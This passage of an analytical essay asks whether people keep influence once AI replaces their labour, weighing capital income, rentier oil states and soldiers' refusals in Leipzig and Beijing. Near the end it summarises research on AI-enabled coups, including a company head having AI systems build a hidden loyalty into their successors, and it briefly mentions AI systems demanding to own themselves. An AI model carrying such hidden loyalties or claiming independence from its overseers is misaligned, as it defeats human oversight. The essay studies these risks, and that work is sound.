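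The comparison between horses and people is imperfect because horses couldn't own property, vote or fight a farmer who wanted to sell them, and their owners decided how many foals were born. A person whose work is worth less than their food can still live on savings, claim a pension or help to elect a different government. But these protections don't come from being needed as a worker, so they don't support the dependence reply.

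### Living on capital

People could lose their wages and still have an income if they owned the machines. A retired baker with shares in the automated bakery can still buy bread, and the bakery still has a customer. If enough people own a share of the machines, they can remain connected to the economy as buyers after their work is no longer needed.

In Korinek and Suh's simulation, once machines can do every job, capital earns 40% a year after wear and tear. A family with $20,000 invested could spend $4,400 in the first year and still have its wealth grow 18% a year, as fast as the economy. After ten years it would be spending about $23,000 a year. Korinek and Suh chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. But if growth were anything like that fast, even modest savings would soon support a family.

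With the same parameters, the version of the model with the scarce mineral instead has the return on capital fall to 4% in the long run, and growth stops. The family then gets $800 a year, while whoever owns the mineral collects a fixed share of everything the economy produces.

A family with no savings would have only its wage, and the poorer half of US households own just 2 or 3% of the country's household wealth. Such families would need to buy shares before wages fell. They would have a few good years to do so in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, but only about three years in all in the five-year scenario. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, and either would need a willing government.

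Ownership would also fix people's positions more firmly than work does. A family with $2 million would spend a hundred times as much as one with $20,000, and that ratio would never change if both saved at the same rate. People without money can now catch up through skill or by starting a business. If machines did everything better, a clever child with no capital would have no obvious way to overtake a less clever one with a lot. Some historians argue that large falls in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, state collapses or plagues.

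Money would buy more as well. A rich man who wants to run a newspaper today has to find good journalists, and some of them will refuse to work for him or insist on printing things he dislikes. With AI journalists, he could run as many copies of the best one as he could pay for. The Google staff who objected to the drone contract had influence because Google couldn't easily hire replacements, and full automation would remove that obstacle for anyone with enough money.

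In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. In Korinek and Suh's model, owners eventually reinvest 56% of output and consume 44%, compared with the 70% that American consumers spend now. Most production would then go into making more machines, though in the model this happens because owners want to consume more later. In Kulveit and colleagues' worse case, absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy.

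I think income from capital could replace wages for many people, but owning capital would give them much less leverage than working does. A company needs its workers every day, whereas it needs investors mostly when it wants to raise money. Once it can pay for its own growth, it pays dividends mainly because the law gives shareholders control over the directors. If that law changed, shareholders would have very little to withhold from the company. Smith says his argument assumes that people own the AI, and he worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own themselves.

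### What jobs data can show so far

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, divides the case for alarm about jobs into three premises: that within a decade or sooner AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, that employers will prefer it and lay off large numbers of people, and that new jobs won't make up for the ones lost. These are mostly predictions, which employment figures can test only as the changes happen.

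The early figures gave them little support. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025) quotes Smith on the unemployment gap between new graduates and other workers, a supposed sign that AI was taking jobs. Martha Gimbel of The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, had pointed out that most of the gap appeared before generative AI existed, and that it had been smaller since ChatGPT came out in 2022 than at its peak in 2021. Smith concluded that the evidence was strongly against the idea that AI was eliminating jobs for new graduates. That was in July 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so his conclusion doesn't settle what was happening in 2026, especially to young people in the jobs that AI does best.

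Anthropic's engineers, who now mostly choose and review, resemble the workers in the middle rows of the table, but a fast-growing AI company isn't a typical employer.

High employment and rising pay in 2026 would be consistent with Korinek and Suh's account, since the wage in the table more than doubles before it collapses. Layoffs in a few professions wouldn't confirm it, because some workers lose their jobs to machines even when wages as a whole are rising. The labour share would be a better early sign because it falls from the start in the table, while wages are still rising. But it has moved for other reasons before, so a change of a point or two would be weak evidence.

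## Oil states: governments that do not need their people's taxes

If wages collapsed, families without savings would need money from a government that could no longer collect much tax from them. Oil states are already partly in this position. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and several of their neighbours have at times taken more than half of their revenue from oil. They give their citizens schools, hospitals and government jobs without charging them income tax. These states still need people for many things, but they have largely stopped needing their people's taxes.

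### Why a ruler bargains with taxpayers

In 1629 Charles I of England dismissed Parliament, and for eleven years he raised money without it, from customs duties, fines and old feudal dues. When he needed an army to fight the Scots and couldn't pay for one, he had to call Parliament back. Louis XVI of France was nearly bankrupt when he summoned the Estates General in 1789, for the first time in 175 years. Many historians think representative government grew partly out of bargains like these, in which rulers gave taxpayers a say in return for money.

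Imagine a king who sends soldiers to collect taxes from a province. They bring back 100 silver coins and cost him 40, which leaves 60. If he lets a council of landowners approve the taxes, they pay 90 without much trouble and collection costs 5, which leaves 85. He gives up some power and his income rises by 42%. Now suppose he finds oil, and foreigners pay him 1,000 coins a year for it. The council would raise his income from 1,060 coins to 1,085, or about 2%, and he may well decide that this isn't worth giving up power for. The landowners can still withhold as much as before, but losing their taxes would now matter much less to him.

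A state that lives on outside income like this is called a rentier state, after the word for someone who lives on rents. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in 1970, in work on Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book, *The Rentier State*. In Beblawi's definition, the income must come from foreigners and go straight to the government, and only a few people must produce it while everyone else distributes or spends it. Luciani argued that a government with enough of this income will tax its people lightly or not at all, making them less likely to demand a say in government.

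Kuwait fits the theory fairly well. Before oil, its ruling family relied on money from pearl merchants and other traders, who expected to be consulted. In 1938, the year prospectors struck oil there, the merchants set up an elected council, and the ruler dissolved it within months. Over the following decades the merchants grew rich and lost much of their political influence. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that the theory applies to the Middle East generally, because heavy taxes there had often caused revolts but had rarely led to demands for democracy.

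### Oil and democracy in 113 countries

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic). He checked whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later, after allowing for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

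A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of the economy, lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products didn't, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money reaches them before it reaches the state.

But oil was far from the whole explanation. States in the Middle East and North Africa scored 3.65 points lower than others even after these adjustments, and once Ross took account of region, the drop in score linked to heavy reliance on oil shrank to about 0.9 points. The data gave only moderate support to the part of the theory about taxes. When he added a measure of how much revenue came from taxes on income, profits and sales, the effect of oil shrank by 17%. Countries that relied more on these taxes were more democratic a year later, but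 the link disappeared after two or three years. Oil states also spent more on government and on their armed forces, and each seemed to explain a little of the effect.

The study has a more serious problem, which Ross reports in a footnote. When he gave each country its own baseline, so that the model compared the country mainly with itself in other years, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. The baselines matter because countries also differ in ways that oil didn't cause. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Sweden can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of their other differences.

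### The same countries over two centuries

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They plotted resource wealth against democracy for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Greater resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in eight countries and more in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In statistical tests covering up to 163 countries, they also found no sign that resources hold democracy back.

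Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and argued that most of those two centuries are of little use for judging oil's effects. No country produced any oil before 1860, and only four produced a significant amount in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. For much of that time, the money also went to a few Western companies. Almost all the oil exporters of the developing world nationalised their industries in the 1970s, and by one estimate the government's share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If the theory is about money that governments control, it should have started to apply around then.

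That is roughly what they found. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil states. The difference remained when the model gave each country its own baseline.

They also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which Haber and Menaldo counted as evidence against the resource curse. But countries without oil democratized further and faster, so oil may still have slowed democratization in the states that had it.

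The effect was modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by one point out of 100 if it came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross think this understates the harm, because other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. They also say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause, so something else about the 1980s could have held the oil states back.

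*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic too, but after allowing for the trend among oil producers, the rise was still about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years. Electoral competition and protests for democracy began to increase around the peak, and government revenue began to fall about a year after it. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, since a government that starts to need its people again seems to give them more of a say. It isn't conclusive, because falling revenue can also weaken a government that never bargains with anyone.

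Specialists still disagree about whether oil helps keep governments authoritarian. Ross's 2015 review found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, call the question unresolved and blame poor measurement. Most studies count what the oil sells for, although the theory concerns profit. A barrel that sells for $60 makes a profit of $55 if it costs $5 to pump, but only $10 if it costs $50.

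Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general curse exists but substantial evidence that a lot of oil stabilises authoritarian rule, which seems about right. So the studies give some support to the idea that a state which doesn't need taxes is under less pressure to share power, but much less to the idea that people lose power they already have. Guyana started pumping oil in 2019 after one of the largest recent discoveries, and Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics had carried on without the transformation the theory of the curse predicts.

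### Norway, Gulf citizens and Gulf workers

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, long after it adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913. Voters and parties who were used to controlling the budget therefore decided what to do with the oil money. They taxed the oil companies heavily, saved much of the proceeds in a public fund and limited how much of it the government could spend each year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, which cover most of what their government spends, so the state has continued to depend on them.

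In the Gulf monarchies, the state pays for citizens' medical care and education, often helps with housing, and employs a large share of working citizens. But Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament. Kuwait has had one for most of the time since 1963, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. Citizens have little say in government, but rulers plainly worry about what they think. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay.

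Most of the builders, taxi drivers and cleaners are foreigners, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents. Under the kafala system, an employer sponsors the worker's residence permit. A builder who complains about unpaid wages may therefore lose both his job and his right to stay, often while he still owes money to the agent who recruited him. Qatar relaxed the system in 2020 and introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, after ten years of criticism from unions and journalists over its preparations for the football World Cup.

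If people did well in proportion to how much a system needed their work, the Gulf's migrant workers would live better than its citizens. The Gulf economies would stop within days without them, but could lose many civil servants without much damage. But many people in Nepal and Bangladesh are waiting for these jobs, so an employer can replace any one migrant, as a Jamaican planter could replace an enslaved worker from the next slave ship. Unlike enslaved people, Gulf workers choose to come, and most can eventually go home, so employers have to offer them something better than what they left behind.

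### Welfare and voice

Gulf citizens live well but have little say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues judge a system by what people want, and by that standard a Gulf state that supplies houses and hospitals could score quite highly. Such a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes but still serves them, which suggests that one tie can break without disaster. Those who think states serve people because they depend on them can reply that the rulers still need their citizens' consent, or at least their quiet, and pay generously for it.

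Having a say in government matters most when the ruler's interests and the people's diverge. After oil prices fell, Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018, then tripled it in 2020 and stopped a monthly cost-of-living allowance for state employees. No elected body voted on any of this. A Norwegian government that did the same would have had to get it through parliament and then face the voters. The Saudi case also doesn't fit well with the theory that taxation leads to representation, because the new taxes haven't brought Saudis an elected parliament.

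The reply contains two claims, that a system which needs people has to look after them reasonably well and that it has to let them influence it. The oil evidence is mostly about the second. It suggests that people can lose influence, or never gain it, while their welfare remains high, but that their welfare then lasts only as long as the ruler has the money and a reason to spend it on them.

### AI in place of oil

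*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), extends the argument to AI. They think that states and companies that earn their money from AI will have less reason to invest in people, much as some oil states have had less reason to build schools or a varied economy. For the past two centuries or so, a state that wanted to be rich and strong needed educated workers, a prosperous middle class and considerable freedom for scientists and businesses. Drago and Laine argue that labour-replacing AI would remove the incentive to support these, even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked.

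Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling, and as a result she pays an extra $400,000 in tax over her life. The treasury gains $250,000, whether or not the minister cares about children. If machines do the work she would have done, she pays almost no extra tax and the treasury loses nearly all of the $150,000. It would then be better off financially putting the money into a data centre, though voters may still want the school and the minister may still believe in education.

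Companies would also have less reason to train people, and Drago and Laine expect automation to begin with the most junior staff and move up. They don't think the outcome is inevitable. They want governments to guard against AI catastrophes without handing control of AI to a small group. They also want stronger democratic institutions and technology that makes ordinary people more productive.

Education has also had political effects that rulers didn't intend. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in mass schooling because they needed skilled workers, and democracy followed about two generations later. A dictator with AI workers could avoid these effects by not investing in mass schooling.

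AI might make governments less dependent on people than oil has, for several reasons. An oil state sells to foreigners who mostly earn wages, so its income depends on people even if they aren't its own. If every large economy had automated, the buyers might be other automated companies. An oil state also needs workers, even if it finds them elsewhere. In Venezuela, staff of the state oil company went on strike in December 2002, and production fell by more than half within weeks. The president, Hugo Chávez, survived by bringing in other people and dismissing about 18,000 strikers. An AI workforce wouldn't have gone on strike. Oil states need soldiers as well, who can refuse orders. Finally, oil runs out, which seems to have helped some countries become more democratic, whereas income from AI might keep growing.

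In other ways oil is a harsher case than AI. Oil brings in large profits because oil that is cheap to extract is scarce. If dozens of companies sold equally good AI, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running it, and most of the benefit would go to users. A government would then have no huge stream of profit to live on, though owners of land, power stations or chip factories might collect one.

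It also matters who gets the money first. Before the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the oil profit, and the later studies find little sign of a curse in that period. A government that taxed a few AI companies and not much else would depend on them. The theory predicts that it would listen to whoever paid it, like the king in the example, and that representation would move from citizens to the companies. The companies might restrain the government, but mainly in their own interest.

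### A state that supports people it doesn't need

The state could replace lost wages by taxing the owners of the machines and paying everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people rely on the state just when it has less reason to serve them. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs their work and cooperation. If it lives on AI profits and pays its citizens, they need the government, and it gains leverage over them.

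Today a baker who criticises the government might annoy a minister, but her wages come from the bakery, and if it sacks her she can try another. If everyone's income came from one office, a minister could stop it, delay it or make it conditional on good behaviour. Even if no minister ever did, the baker would know that one could. Shares in the automated bakery would protect her better because no single official pays out all dividends, though she would still rely on the courts to enforce her ownership.

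The same trade-off appears when people ask the state to protect them from AI propaganda, because a government that can decide what an AI system may say to its citizens could also use that power to protect itself.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, described the politics of such a society in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. When people earn their own living, he said, a neighbour's success does them little harm. If everyone lives on a fixed sum that the state divides up, more for one group means less for another, so each has a reason to argue that the other deserves less. He compared the citizens to baby birds cheeping for food. He also thinks that a government could hardly tolerate today's level of civil disobedience if 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, and that it would restrict protest. He conceded that people could also press together for a larger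 total.

Duvenaud summarized the past few centuries by saying, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Sugar slavery shows how bad life can get even for people who are needed. But his fear about redistribution doesn't depend on the summary, because people can lose even a weak protection.

Pensioners are a counterexample to the shifted burden. Most don't work and many live largely on money from the state, yet they are among the groups that politicians in rich democracies are most afraid to upset. In Britain, governments since 2011 have generally promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price growth, earnings growth and 2.5%. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which has helped them more than any economic need for them.

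However, pensioners live among people who work. Their children pay taxes, and most workers have a reason to defend pensions because they expect to draw one themselves. Pensioners can also say that they paid for theirs. If a generation had never worked and its children never would, it would have votes but not these allies.

Alaska is a closer match. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid each resident a yearly share of a fund built from oil revenue. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment from about $2,000 to about $1,000. The cut became a main issue in the next election, and the winner had campaigned to restore the full amount. The legislature still hasn't returned to the old formula. So Alaskans who paid no state income tax kept their votes and used them with partial success. But they still had jobs, and they lived under a federal constitution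 that Alaska's governor could not change.

### Democracies that were rich first

The strongest objection to the intelligence curse argument is that countries already rich and democratic before the change may keep their institutions. Ross found that oil does most damage in poor countries. In his model, a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points on a ten-point democracy scale if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

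This is decent evidence that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Voters who already control the budget can decide how to share a windfall, while voters in a dictatorship have to win control from a ruler the windfall has just strengthened. Parties, courts and newspapers also protect each other, politicians who break the rules risk prison if they lose, and none of this requires citizens to pay much tax.

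But every rich democracy on record still needed its people. Norway had oil, and it also had fishermen, engineers and nurses who paid taxes and could strike. The survival of rich democracies might also depend on the work their people do. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic growth leads to democracy mainly when it produces educated people with specialised jobs, who are used to thinking for themselves and whose skills give them bargaining power. In his view wealth alone does little, or Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. If he is right, and a country grew rich on AI while its people's skills lost their value, then even if it started with a constitution like Norway's, it might come to resemble Kuwait more than Norway.

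Wealth also protects democracy less than it seemed to in 1997. Elected governments in Turkey and Hungary have since weakened courts and the press without abolishing elections. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades before Chávez and his successor dismantled its democratic institutions. Duvenaud worries about democracies even if no dictator takes over. He expects that voters would go on choosing between parties, but that each party in office would find it had to automate to keep up with other countries.

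The history of oil can't settle this, because no oil democracy has gone through the whole change. Norway's example suggests that the time to write the rules for sharing the income is while people still pay most of the taxes. But only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy. For most of the others, the relevant oil states are the dictatorships, where income that didn't depend on the people seems to have helped rulers stay in power.

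## Soldiers who refuse to fire, and weapons that cannot refuse

An oil state can do without its people's taxes, but it still needs soldiers to protect it. The Shah of Iran had oil money and one of the largest armies in the Middle East. He left the country in January 1979 after a year of protests, and on 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and ordered their men back to barracks. The government he had left behind fell that day.

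### The people between a ruler and the ruled

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body. Any other power he has must come from the people he rules, and he would fall if they stopped serving him. La Boétie explained the tyrant's reach by a hierarchy of people who profit from his rule: five or six close to him, six hundred under them, and six thousand under those.

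The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in his 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government". He argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so governors depend on what people think of them. A sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his guards like men. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into practical advice in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*, which lists 198 methods of protest and non-cooperation.

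The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A ruler can personally force only a few people to do anything.
2. To rule a country, the ruler therefore needs enforcers, such as soldiers and police.
3. The ruler can't personally force all the enforcers either, so they must have some other reason to obey.
4. Enforcers can refuse.
5. If enough of them refuse at once, the ruler loses power. A ruler who wants to last has to avoid giving orders that many of them would refuse.

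This applies the dependence reply to force, and it has two weak points. First, enforcers may obey because each expects the others to obey and would be punished for standing out, so they may obey a ruler they don't approve of. Second, a ruler's dependence on enforcers protects the enforcers much better than it protects everyone else. Ordinary people benefit only if the enforcers care about them or come from among them.

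Rulers have often looked for enforcers who won't refuse orders. The sultans Hume wrote about used mamluks, soldiers who had been bought abroad as boys. In early 2011, Egypt's army, made up largely of conscripts, announced it would not use force against the crowds in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned. Bahrain's king faced huge protests that February, but he had recruited many of his police from Pakistan, Yemen and other countries. They fired on the protesters, Saudi troops arrived in March, and he kept his throne.

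### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig marched for reform after Monday prayers in the churches. The government meant to stop the march on 9 October. Four months earlier the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing, and East Germany's parliament had publicly supported the crackdown. According to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, Leipzig hospitals cleared whole wards that day and prepared extra blood.

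The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle describes the plan in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999). Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had told local party chiefs to prevent any more "riots". The Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 men, including police, soldiers, units of the Stasi (the secret police) and factory militias made up of part-time volunteers from local workplaces. Another 5,000 or so party members and officials had instructions to argue with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, the forces would split it, surround the pieces and arrest the leaders. The authorities also openly threatened to use firearms.

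By half past six more than 70,000 people were marching, about nine for every member of the security forces. At 6.35 Straßenburg got the interior minister's agreement that his men should only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, ordered them to do nothing unless attacked, and nobody attacked. Hackenberg had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station, but the march had passed it by the time Krenz called back. *October 9, 1989*, a short account by the Leipzig museum Runde Ecke, gives Hackenberg more of the credit. It reports that he revoked the order on his own because he couldn't reach Honecker. Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

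In Hertle's account, nobody in Leipzig disobeyed an order to shoot, because the commanders gave up before testing whether their men would obey one. They had reason for doubt. Only one militia battalion turned up at full strength. In five other companies, between 40% and 58% of the men came, and the rest stayed at home or changed sides. The militiamen lived in the city and might have met a colleague or a daughter in the crowd.

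Hertle thinks the size of the crowd decided the outcome. But 8,000 armed men who were willing to shoot could probably have scattered 70,000 unarmed people. The crowd's size mattered because it left the commanders a choice between a massacre and a retreat, and they did not want a massacre.

### Beijing, May and June 1989

On 17 May 1989 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided to impose martial law on Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. The next day Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army, left a hospital bed to receive his orders. His army had to send 15,000 troops to the capital by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Most of what people know about his response comes from a six-hour video of his court-martial in 1990, which appeared online in late 2025.

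In Human Rights in China's translation of the trial, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu says he told his superiors that this was a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He argued that the police should be enough, and that if the army had to come, it should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said the lines are clear in a battle, but here good and bad people were mixed together. When his superiors insisted that he pass on the order, he answered that they could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

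Xu was less defiant than his reputation suggests. Torigian (2026) points out in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that Xu passed the order on by telephone, and that his fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all. But Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the military commission, had decided the night before to remove him. Xu told the court that the army as a unit should carry out the order, and that he was only unwilling to take part himself.

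The 38th went without him. On 20 May residents filled the streets and kept it out of the centre. On the night of 3 June it returned with other units, and the soldiers fired, killing hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu argued in his defence that the soldiers would enforce martial law whether or not he commanded them. He got five years in prison and died in 2021 (Firstpost, *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths*).

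### Why Leipzig's commanders gave way and Beijing's did not

There was plenty of reluctance in Beijing, so reluctance doesn't explain the difference. Torigian reports that seven retired generals wrote a letter asking for a peaceful solution, as did two retired marshals. Zhao Ziyang, the head of the party, refused to enforce martial law, and most of the party's top committee thought it was a terrible idea.

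But Deng had time and replacements. He could remove one general overnight, wait two weeks and bring in units from other parts of the country, whose soldiers had no neighbours in the crowd. The Leipzig commanders had to decide within minutes, with the forces they had and without a firm order from Berlin. East Germany's leaders had also relied on outside troops in the past. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising there in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops in their barracks.

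It also matters whether people refuse together. A ruler with 100 army units might need 30 of them to clear a square. If each commander tosses a coin to decide whether to obey, the chance of getting fewer than 30 is about one in 60,000. If one commander tosses a coin and the rest copy the result, the ruler fails half the time, although each commander is as likely to refuse as before.

This may be why the party punished Xu so quickly. The students heard at once that something had happened to him, and Torigian thinks Yang felt he needed to make an example of Xu. China's current leader, Xi Jinping, has told officers that the party survived 1989 because the military stayed loyal. Xi clearly believes he depends on his soldiers, but he has responded with purges and political education, which give Chinese citizens no more say in how they are governed.

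### Defections in 323 campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. When the state cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth think one important reason is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and make it easier for the government's supporters to change sides, including its security forces, who can more safely join a crowd that isn't shooting at them.

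These numbers are less reliable than they look. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin 2020) added campaigns from the nineteenth century and some that Anisin thought the original list had missed, and the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell to 48%. He also objected to how researchers had classified campaigns in which unarmed protesters fought back. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply by supporters of nonviolent methods, accepts that he raises valuable points. Other researchers reran the statistics and found that the advantage over violent campaigns depends heavily on which cases and variables are included. Nonviolent campaigns have also succeeded less often since 2001.

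Showing that defections cause success is harder still. Soldiers are readier to abandon a ruler who is already losing, so defections and victories would occur together even if the defections changed nothing. Leipzig and Cairo are better evidence than the averages, because in both cases the security forces held back before the leader fell.

### Mass armies and the vote

In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread more because of competition between states than because of moral progress. Like Drago and Laine, he thinks states needed educated, free citizens to grow rich, and he adds that they needed such citizens to build good armies too. Governments also had to let people move about without asking permission, because people had to get to work.

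This depends partly on armies having needed many people. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew very large after railways made it possible to move and feed them. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, often credited with creating the mass army, was a turning point in how many men states mobilised. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise weapons let states deliver explosives from a distance, which made large armies less useful. Technology had therefore reduced great powers' need for soldiers before AI became a concern.

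Military service sometimes brought the vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men of 21 and to men who had served in the war from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 and until 1918 gave richer men's votes more weight in elections to its own parliament. The Soviet Union had an enormous army and very good schools but no free elections. South Africa's mines and factories couldn't run without Black workers, yet until 1986 its pass laws controlled where those workers could live and travel. New Zealand, on the other hand, gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

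The timing also fits Duvenaud's claim poorly. Dozens of countries became democracies after the mid-1970s, just as the great powers were giving up mass armies, and the United States did not take the vote away from young men when it stopped conscripting them in 1973. He could answer that these countries still needed educated workers. That may be right, but it means that states can stop needing soldiers without much damage to democracy as long as they still need workers. The military part of his claim is most convincing as an explanation of when existing parliaments let more people vote.

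### Surveillance and weapons with fewer people behind them

Repression used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi employed about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 East Germans, and even more informers. If 16 million people each spent 20 minutes a day on the telephone, with two people on each call, they would produce about 2.7 million hours of conversation a day. Listening to all of it would take more than 330,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and any of them might warn a friend. Software that did the same job for ten cents per hour of conversation would cost about $270,000 a day.

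Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour would let them do so without changing the law. In many countries, people have put up with harsh laws partly because officials rarely enforced them.

Weapons have moved more slowly towards autonomy. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but most weapons that choose their own targets must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both sides a reason to fit drones with software that steers them to the target after the operator loses contact. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade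 said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with drones and ground robots and without infantry. People still steered those machines and could have refused, but they were out of sight of the men they were attacking.

### Coups without soldiers

Davidson and his co-authors, at the research organisation Forethought, worry about a different use of force, in which a few people take over a state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone planning a coup has trouble finding support. If machines could replace soldiers completely, one person might be able to seize power without anyone's support.

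Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen even if AI systems have no goals of their own. A head of state, who is often the formal head of the armed forces, could insist that military AI systems obey his orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had settled how they should respond to illegal orders. The head of an AI company could have the AI systems that do its research build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including systems the army bought. If the company was far ahead of everyone else, it might be impossible for outsiders to find the loyalty. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize many weapons at once, especially if the weapons shared the same software.

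A plotter might not need much of the army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that 60 soldiers carried out in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten carried out in Ghana in 1981, both of which succeeded because nobody else intervened. These coups suggest a limit on the argument that rulers depend on consent, since ten armed men need very little cooperation if everyone else does nothing. They also suggest a limit on the danger from machines, since a plotter with a hundred armed robots would still need most human soldiers, judges and members of the public to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues reply that the plotter could use hacking to disable the other forces.

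Their scenarios are invented and assume AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, as well as robots that can do a soldier's job. They don't estimate how many leaders would try to seize power, and they think precautions could make the risk very low. But replacing soldiers who might refuse orders takes less capable AI than they assume. Honecker would have been in a stronger position with 8,000 machines that obeyed him, even if they were no cleverer than his militia.

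The period after a coup may matter more. A dictator who relies on people has to keep paying and flattering La Boétie's five or six, and the six hundred under them, because they could replace him. Davidson and colleagues point out that a dictator with loyal machines could dismiss even the people who had helped him. Strikes might not hurt him if AI systems did the strikers' work.

### How much human reluctance was worth

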